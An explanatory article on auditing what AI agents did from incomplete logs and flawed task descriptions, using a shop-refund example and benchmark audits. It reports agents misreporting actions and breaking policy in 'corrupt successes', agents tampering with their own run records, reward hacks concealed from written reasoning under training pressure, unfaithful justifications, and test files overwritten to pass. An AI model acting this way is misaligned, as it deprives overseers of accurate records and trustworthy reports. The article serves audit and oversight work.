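# Auditing what an AI system did when the logs are incomplete or the task description is wrong

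## What is a retrospective audit of an AI system, and what does it start from?

A retrospective audit of an AI system examines its behaviour after it has finished a task or an incident has come to light. The auditor has to establish what the system did, whether it was capable of the task, and whether it followed its instructions. Most of the recent evidence on such audits concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Agents can delete files, send email and pay out money, so the effects of their errors can last after the conversation ends.

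The assessor, the person or model that judges the system's behaviour, usually did not watch the run and depends on a log and a task description. A log is any record of what the system did, whoever wrote it. A transcript is the log of one run of an agent, from its instructions to its final answer. A task description is the assessor's statement of what the agent had to do and which limits applied. Logs can have gaps, and task descriptions can be wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, all from the evidence available.

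Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that headphones delivered 41 days ago have stopped working and asks for the $140 back. The shop's current policy allows refunds for faulty goods within 60 days of delivery, and a staff member must approve any refund above $100 before it is paid. The shop's AI customer-service agent looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, requests and receives a supervisor's approval, refunds the $140 and sends a confirmation. A month later, the shop's accountant wants to know whether the refund was in order.

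### Audits, monitors and scores

Live monitoring works on a run that is still going, so a monitor can stop the $140 before it leaves the account. The accountant comes too late for that but has the whole run and whatever followed from it, such as a complaint, while the monitor has to decide from the steps so far. The tools overlap a good deal. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for any automated method that finds patterns in logs, and the same scanner can run during execution or long afterwards. The data overlap too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy agents to run their alerts on audit data. As Nian and colleagues point out, an auditor can piece together what survives in the record but cannot add a field that nobody captured.

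A benchmark score is further removed from what happened in a single run. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a grading procedure, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes. It summarizes many runs without explaining the result of any of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 computer-security exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate doesn't distinguish those attempts from ones where the agent tried the task and failed.

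In measurement theory, internal validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. When internal validity is low, a decision based on the score can be wrong. For example, an agent scores too high if it finds the answers online, and too low if the test machine lacks a program it needs.

External validity is the degree to which the measured ability carries over to real use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same on a customer-service benchmark. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade, a difference that would matter to a shop whose customers often make such demands.

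Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the score is meant to describe. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight budget that cuts a run short. This damages internal validity if the score is meant to describe an agent's general skill at cyberattacks, and external validity if it is meant to describe only that configuration, including its budget.

### Competence and conduct

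An audit of the refund must answer two questions. The competence question is whether the system was able to do the task, and the conduct question is whether it acted within its instructions and limits, whatever the result. If the agent had paid the $140 without asking anyone, the right customer would have received the right sum, but the agent would have broken the approval rule. It could also have followed every rule without completing the task, for example if it had obtained approval, met an error in the payment tool, and honestly told the customer that it could not finish.

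AI agents often complete a task but misbehave while doing it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined the successes of three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. They call a success "corrupt" if the agent reached the correct end state but broke a rule, misreported a rule or a fact, claimed an action it had not taken, or disregarded the customer's wishes or questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 76% of Mistral-Large-3's in the shop and 78% at the airline. When corrupt successes were excluded, Mistral-Large-3's success rate in the shop fell from 68% to 16%, below that of a model it had originally outscored.

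These figures cover more than conduct in the strict sense, since an unanswered question also counts. They come from a judge model, a language model used as an assessor. The judge was GPT-5, and some of the runs it assessed were its own. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes at the airline by hand and upheld 94% to 95% of them. This suggests there were few false alarms (flagged faults that did not occur), but it doesn't show how many misses there were (faults that occurred but the judge did not flag).

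*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of customer-relations work, shows the reverse pattern. Sixteen systems each attempted 165 tasks that carried explicit prohibitions. The agent did nothing forbidden in 91.2% of all trials, but it did nothing forbidden and also completed everything the task required in only 66.8%. The first figure doesn't necessarily show restraint, because, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, an agent can avoid a forbidden action by refusing it, by doing nothing, or because it never had access to the necessary tool. The same ambiguity affects AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, and the one with the safest AgentHarm score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model. The score measures how little of each harmful task a model completes and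 doesn't count refusals separately, so inability and restraint both raise it.

Systems that complete more tasks also tend to follow instructions better. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, the correlation between task completion and a measure of compliance was between 0.87 and 0.91. This is little help in judging a single run. In one set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks and satisfied every item on the checklist in 19.0%, so in at least 24.6% of tasks it completed the task but missed an instruction.

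Looking only at results seems right for judging an agent's competence, but it can miss violations of rules about how the agent does the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. But if the rule is "approval before payment", the final balance of the customer's account is the same whether or not the agent got approval first.

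### What a full record holds

Answering the conduct question therefore requires more of the record than answering the competence question. Kirgis and colleagues divide a full record into inputs, execution and outputs. Much of this record comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts and feeds results back to it. A test also has an evaluation harness, which sets up the environment, runs the tasks, records the steps and handles the grading. The table shows the three parts of the record for the headphones.

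| Part | What it holds | In the refund run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The user's request; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); the tools; the conditions for stopping | The customer's message; the shop's instructions with the refund policy; tools for orders, identity checks, approvals and payments |
| Execution | The model's written reasoning; each tool call with its arguments; results and error messages | Order lookup with delivery date; identity check; approval request and the supervisor's answer; payment call for $140 |
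| Outputs | The final answer or submission; in a test, also the grader's input, its rubric (the written criteria) and its decision | The confirmation to the customer; a grade only if someone ran one |

A transcript records what the agent said and did, which may differ from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund, the assessor therefore wants the payment system's own entry as well as the agent's account. The record should also include the grading, because judge models vary from one reading to the next and matching rules can be brittle, so a bare "fail" may reflect the grader more than the agent.

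Assessors also check a record's coverage and integrity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. A log can have perfect integrity but poor coverage, because a digital signature protects only the entries that exist. An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

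### Four versions of the task

"The task" sounds like one thing, but an audit can involve four, and they need not agree.

In the shop's case, the designer's intent is for people with broken headphones to get their money back and for nobody to get money by fraud. The refund policy is an attempt to turn that intent into rules, but the rules can fail to achieve it.

One starting point is the instructions the agent received. These can differ from the customer's request, and even from the shop's policy, because the scaffold and the model's provider may each add text. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, therefore records the original user request separately from the prompt that reached the model.

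A grader can also encode a different task from the shop's. Anthropic's guide gives a reasonable illustration of a grader for a refund task. It requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100, a confirmation, a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and a judge model rates the agent's manner. This grader would fail the headphones refund because $140 is above its cap, and it has no check for approval.

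Finally, an assessment depends on what evidence the assessor has. Cao and colleagues gave their judge model the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the judge model receives only the user's instruction and the agent's visible replies, and ordinary programs check the tool calls and the database. A judge model with only that evidence could assess whether the agent's messages about the refund were polite and clear, but not whether anyone had approved the refund.

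Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy on a flight-booking problem and reached a better result for the customer, but the test counted the attempt as a failure. The policy's wording supports the opposite verdict, and the designer's intention could support either.

### One refund, three verdicts

With the full record and the current policy, the accountant's question is easy to answer. The payment system shows that $140 went to the right customer, so the agent was competent to do this task. Its conduct was also in order, because day 41 falls within the 60 days and the approval system holds a supervisor's consent to this sum for this order, timed before the payment. It helps that different systems recorded these entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a constructed case in which an agent's own log shows that a user confirmed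 an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has none for it, and under that firm's policy the confirmation does not count.

If the approval request and its answer were missing from the log, the competence verdict would stand because the order and the payment would still be there, but the conduct verdict would not. The remaining entries would be equally consistent with a run in which the supervisor approved the refund and one in which the agent never asked. The correct verdict would be "undecidable", meaning that the available records neither support nor contradict the claim that the agent followed the policy. Nian and colleagues state the general rule that if a policy depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every recorded step that could settle whether the policy was followed, no number of other entries will settle it.

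A missing approval record may mean that the approval was skipped or that it was given but not recorded. An assessor who assumes either explanation could report a violation that didn't happen or overlook one that did. Zhao and colleagues treat the missing record as proof of a violation only when the approval system's log is known to be complete for the period and contains no approval.

In the third version, the log is complete again and every entry is authentic, but the accountant has last year's policy, which allowed refunds for only 30 days. The refund on day 41 now looks like a clear breach. The competence verdict changes too, because the agent should have declined the request under the old rule and so appears to have misread a date. Both findings are false alarms. If the shop had instead shortened the period from 60 days to 30, the same mistake would have produced a miss. A careful assessor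 could notice the gap left by the missing approval, but nothing in the accountant's copy of the policy shows that it is out of date.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose naming the policy and its version before anyone reads the records. The accountant could also catch the mismatch later, because the transcript includes the policy text that the agent received, and comparing the two documents would show 60 days in one and 30 in the other. The comparison would not show which text was in force on the day of the refund, so the accountant would also need the shop's dated history of the policy. If the agent had the wrong version, it followed its instructions and still broke the shop's rules, and the fault lies with whoever keeps the system prompt up to date.

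## Why are the records of what an AI system did incomplete?

The approval record for the headphones refund could be missing or incomplete for several reasons. The approval software may never have written to the log, or it may have written "approved" without the sum or the order number. The shop may have deleted the entry on schedule, or a manager may be withholding it because it contains the supervisor's personal details. Someone, possibly the agent itself, may have altered it. Knowing the cause helps an auditor decide what to try next, because a manager can hand over a withheld record and a backup may contain a deleted one, but nobody can recover a record that was never made.

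### Missing entries and missing fields

Agent logs are often least complete where a run departs from the plan. Nian and colleagues report that error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing or poorly represented. In their example, the log shows that a company's agent looked up customer records and sent an email. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked that email, and that a person approved a rewritten version. An auditor who sees only the lookup and the email can't tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around a block.

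Published descriptions of agents have a similar imbalance. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, to see which control functions each one clearly showed. Monitoring traces were clear in 37, the points where a person or a rule can stop the agent in six, and ways to recover from a wrong action in two. These counts cover only what developers publish, and a company may have controls it doesn't mention. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so a random sample would probably show these controls less often.

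The time it takes to record tool calls doesn't seem to be why records are incomplete. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program some of them built, which sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it runs. It records the call's arguments, output, time and policy decision, and logs blocked and approved calls as separate events. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis can only record calls that pass through it, and it doesn't capture the whole chain of delegation behind a call.

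A log entry can exist but lack a field, such as the chain of delegation behind an action. Suppose one agent delegates a task to another, which picks a third-party add-on that fetches sensitive data from an outside service. The log may contain the second agent's call but not who started the task or how the agent chose the add-on. The auditor then knows which component acted but not who was responsible. Shi and DiFranzo give another example, a trace that records tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them. In the shop, the accountant would then be unable to tell whether the agent was working under the 30-day rule or the 60-day rule.

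### Records lost after someone made them

Part or all of a record can also disappear later. If the shop's logging software caps the length of each stored result, it will cut off the end of a long order history. If the agent runs on a temporary machine that resets after each job, any log kept only on that machine is erased too. And if the shop deletes logs after 30 days, an accountant who arrives a month later may find none.

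Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely paste agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip out the information about how the agent produced it. Also, when several companies run parts of one system, each may hold only its own part of the trace. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it. With all agent names removed, the method still attributed text to the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, against 0% to 4.2% for the methods they compared it with. However, it only helps identify which agent wrote which text, so it couldn't restore a lost record of an approval.

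The law sets minimum logging requirements for some AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A customer-service agent that pays small refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

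The Act is also fairly general about what logs must contain. It requires them to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. A log could therefore meet the six-month rule and still lack the field an auditor needs. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, but they have been delayed. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, citing the delay, proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

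### Records that someone withholds or alters

Privacy rules can keep records from the people trying to find a fault, even when those people work for the company that holds the records. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that these limits protected users but also kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find or reproduce the bugs.

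Companies also withhold records to protect trade secrets, and security teams may remove passwords or network details before an outsider sees a log. Shi and DiFranzo note that a full trace may expose sensitive data or proprietary reasoning, while a short summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They suggest giving each audience its own view, linked to the same source record by a shared action identifier. The accountant could then see the approval's time, amount and order number without the supervisor's personal details. Nian and colleagues list redaction and encryption among the possible compromises, but concede they haven't established which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit.

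An agent that can write to its own log can also alter it. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, mentions that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own run records.

### Measuring what is missing

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging whether a record can support an audit, with two metrics for each. The metrics count "policy-relevant" actions, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. They aren't meant to cover everything that happens inside the model.

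| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened | **Action coverage rate:** share of relevant actions that appear in the record. **Record fidelity:** average share of the necessary fields that survive, among actions that appear |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | **Lifecycle phase coverage:** share of the run's phases that the auditor can identify. **Gap burden:** total length of the other phases, in steps or in time |
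| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the rules | **Structural policy decidability rate:** share of machine-checkable rules that the record can settle. **Audit detection latency:** time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | **Attribution completeness:** share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. **Attribution chain depth:** average length of the recovered chain |
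| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | **Integrity strength:** one of four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. **Verification cost:** time needed to check the whole record |

A slightly longer version of the refund has ten relevant actions. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date, verifies the customer's identity and retrieves the refund policy. It requests approval and receives it. Its first payment call fails and a second succeeds. It then updates the support ticket and sends the confirmation. In this example, an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each action: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time.

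The log contains eight of the ten actions and is missing the approval request and the answer. Five of the eight entries have all four fields the auditor needs. The other three (the policy retrieval, the ticket update and the confirmation) have only the tool and the time.

- Action coverage rate = 8 / 10 = 0.80
- Record fidelity = (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.81

Fidelity is an average over the recorded actions only, so the two missing ones don't lower it. If the shop deleted the three thin entries, fidelity would rise to 1.00 while coverage fell to 0.50, so anyone who quotes one figure should quote the other. Multiplying the original coverage and fidelity gives 0.65, which in this example is the share of all the necessary fields that the auditor can recover.

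To measure lifecycle coverage, the auditor has to divide the run into phases. Suppose there are five: checking the request, obtaining approval, paying, retrying the payment and closing the case. The auditor can identify every phase except approval, so phase coverage is 4 / 5 = 0.80 and the gap burden is two actions. Nian and colleagues want both numbers because a phase coverage of 0.90 could mean that one step is missing or that 1,000 are.

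None of these averages accounts for which actions are missing. If the log had lost the ticket update and the confirmation instead of the approval, coverage would still be 0.80, but the accountant could check the approval rule. The decidability rate, which is the share of rules that can be checked from the log, is closer to what the accountant wants. Suppose the shop has four rules, on the 60-day limit, the identity check, the amount and the approval. The log is enough to check the first three, so the rate is 3 / 4 = 0.75. But this rate still counts every rule equally, even though the accountant is worried about the approval rule, which can't be checked.

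Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds chosen for that deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how slow or laborious an audit would be. The scheme is still largely a proposal, because they give no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds and have not yet measured all five dimensions together on a deployed system. It also covers only rules that a program can check, such as "approval before payment". It is much harder to tell from a list of fields whether a system broke a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

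### "Did not happen" and "was not recorded"

The calculation above used the total number of actions, ten, which the accountant doesn't know. The accountant has only a log with eight entries. If the agent had skipped the approval, those same eight entries would be a complete log, with a coverage of 8 / 8. The action coverage rate is therefore easy to measure in an experiment, where the researcher knows what the agent did, and hard to measure in a real audit.

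The same is true of phase coverage, which counts phases that occurred. Nian and colleagues suggest that software could write a marker at the start and end of each phase, though they regard the measurement problem as open. If the log had both markers for the approval phase but nothing between them, the accountant would know that entries were missing. If both markers were absent, the accountant again couldn't tell whether the phase had been skipped or had gone unrecorded, unless the software also wrote an entry whenever it skipped the phase.

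Numbering the entries helps in a similar way. A jump from entry 4 to entry 7 shows that two entries are missing, but if the logger never received the approval events, the numbering will have no gap. To detect those missing events, the accountant needs a count from another source, such as the approval system's own list of requests.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A log can also contain every word the model wrote and still leave out why it acted. Current models usually write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which summarizes a UK AI Security Institute report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, describes the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. An auditor could mistake it for a full account of the agent's reasons.

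Anthropic tested that assumption in an April 2025 experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

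Those models are now old, and the test is strict. Exame also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures. So if the mention rate is 25%, the other 75% of the reasoning may still be useful to an auditor. But when the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is only weak evidence that the influence was absent.

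Training can make the omissions worse. Google studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, in a small training run separate from its products. The training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

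As a rough illustration, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned about 89. If hacking grew by the same 26% as its telltale features, there were 126 hacks at the end, of which the model mentioned about 80. An auditor who counted only the mentions would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors.

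Models also need to write less than they used to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, one test required models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they give an idea of how much thinking models can now do without leaving any text.

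The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use, without such instructions. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

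OpenAI's researchers studied the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary in the Russian business magazine Инк, they attribute the shift to shorter written reasoning partly to growing capability, and partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power, which gives a company that handles millions of requests a reason to prefer shorter reasoning.

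None of this shows that the models intend to hide anything. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. But an auditor is missing the same information whether the model concealed a reason or had no need to write it out. The gap may widen if future systems store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, which Taylor warns could happen. Even a complete copy of such a memory might be unreadable.

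Outside auditors may not get the raw reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model and withheld the original text. An auditor with only such a summary can't tell whether a missing reason was absent from the original or left out of the summary. The UK AI Security Institute has had better access, but with conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The institute has also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, so an OpenAI model checking the reasoning could miss the same problems as the OpenAI model that wrote it.

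## How do task descriptions come to be wrong, and how are the errors found?

Even with a complete log, the accountant could reach the wrong verdict on the headphones by using last year's refund policy. A task description can also be wrong because its author left out something that seemed obvious, two people wrote conflicting parts, or a website that the task relies on changed. Many tests of coding agents have a further problem because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular repair, and benchmark designers later reused them to judge every other repair.

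Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, because researchers can compare the instructions, the expected answer and many runs of the same task. A company's own task descriptions may have higher or lower error rates than those below.

### Six kinds of error

The table applies six common errors to the refund.

| Error | Example | Possible wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous instruction | The policy allows 60 days but doesn't specify whether they start at purchase or delivery | The agent miscounted the days |
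| Instruction that contradicts the policy | A checklist demands immediate payment, but the policy requires approval above $100 | The agent was wrong to wait |
| Wrong reference answer | Someone typed the expected refund as $104 instead of $140 | The agent overpaid |
| Test that checks something else | The test looks for a confirmation email, not a payment | The agent paid, when it only sent the email |
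| Impossible task | The agent has no payment tool | The agent lacks the skill to process a refund |
| Hidden dependency on the environment | The payment tool needs an outside server, which is offline | The agent can't use the payment tool |

These categories overlap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks an agent to set up a simulated Windows 3.11 computer so that an outside program can control its keyboard. The test connects through a specific file path that the instructions don't mention. This error could be classed as incomplete instructions or as an overly strict test, depending on which the designer would rather change.

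Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate faults in a benchmark's tasks from faults in its grading. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. An accidentally impossible task lacks task validity because even a fully capable agent will fail it. A wrong reference answer damages outcome validity because an agent can complete the task and still be marked as failing.

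### The τ-bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests under a written policy. A model plays each customer, following instructions the agent can't see, and the grader compares the agent's actions with an answer key. The audit used runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

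The researchers first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that the more capable agents failed relatively often. More capable agents should normally do better, so the second pattern suggests that the grader may be penalizing correct behaviour. The researchers used these tasks to develop a rubric for two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judge received the transcript, the policy and the answer key. It could attribute the failure to the benchmark only after ruling out that the agent had broken the policy or failed to do what the customer asked. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

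They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the answer key was inconsistent with the policy. Several of these keys expected the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous. One referred to a "wasted" certificate without defining the term.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was wrong. In one of these, the date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent's tool returned.

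Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect on pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then

pass^5 for that task = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight successes in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and in 56 of them all five are successes, so pass^5 is 56 / 252 = 0.22. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. This is a demanding measure, but a reasonable one for a company whose agent will meet the same request many times.

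Across the 13 models, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the figure for the faulty tasks, but simple arithmetic supplies it. Each group contains half the tasks, so the overall average is halfway between the two group averages:

20.8% = (40.0% + x) / 2, which gives x = 1.6%

Agents therefore succeeded on all five attempts at the faulty tasks only about 1.6% of the time. Their success rate on single attempts may have been higher, since an agent with a 44% chance on each attempt would succeed five times in a row about 1.6% of the time (0.44^5 ≈ 0.016).

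The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the manual check, not from the doubling of the score. Removing any 25 tasks with a pass^5 of zero would raise the average to 41.6%, even if those tasks were sound but very hard. An earlier manual check of the same 50 tasks by researchers at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own analysis, provides some support for their findings. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. The two teams therefore agreed in rejecting 40% of the benchmark, and 58% was rejected by at least one of them.

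The judge models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Their flags would have been useful for choosing which tasks to check, but about a third of GPT-5's and a quarter of Sonnet's would have been false alarms.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

The rubric in that audit applied only to failed runs, so it couldn't find faults that let an agent pass undeservedly. Zhu and colleagues had found a serious fault of this kind in the same benchmark a year earlier. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checked only that the database was unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed all of these tasks and scored 38%,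 while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

An agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^5 would also be 38%. That is well above the 20.8% average of the 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues examined, assuming the tasks didn't change between the two studies. The benchmark's errors lowered the scores of agents that followed the policy and also gave credit to an agent that never read it.

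Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. Some faults inflated scores and others lowered them. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, the random inputs varied too little, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld's web browser section, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

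A fairly easy way to find such faults is to run the grader on attempts whose correct verdict is already clear. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use tests like this in *Veritas* to decide which official graders they can trust. The grader has to accept the reference solution and reject some of the other attempts, including empty and unfinished ones. On some benchmarks, they also delete one check from the grader to see whether any verdict changes. If none does, their set of attempts is too limited to show whether that check works.

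An empty attempt would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's refusals. But this method is poor at detecting tests that are too strict, because the tests were usually written around the reference solution. An auditor needs a correct solution that differs from the reference to find those tests.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Experts can't check every benchmark by hand, so Wang and colleagues built agents to do it. One collects a task's files, and a second, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects them for faults in the instructions, the environment and the evaluation. The second agent must cite the file that supports each finding and suggest a repair. It judges severity by estimating whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could write a solution that passes the tests. A clear task counts as sound even if it is very difficult.

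The audit found a major fault in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it covered and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%), where most tasks have a single numerical answer and need no special environment. They were most common in safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%), many of which rely on judge models or complicated rubrics.

These rates include some false alarms. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so accuracy on the others is less certain. The auditing agent also missed some faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently repaired 21 faults of the kind the audit looks for. The agent fully identified 14 and partly identified three, even though it could read logs of earlier runs as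 well as the task files.

Logs helped auditors find faulty tasks. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without logs, the share of tasks found to have a major fault was on average 8.5 percentage points higher with logs. On most of these benchmarks, the extra findings weren't confined to runs where the agent failed, so they can't all be explained by auditors being too quick to blame the task for a failure.

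### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

SWE-bench is probably the most heavily audited family of agent benchmarks. Each task gives the agent a code repository and a description of a problem. Hidden tests, taken from the change that originally fixed the problem, then grade the agent's changes to the code. In 2024, OpenAI had developers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

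That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

In one faulty task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem with a function of any other name still fails. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

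A fault like this can also raise the score of a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A competent agent that worked only from the description could fail the same tests.

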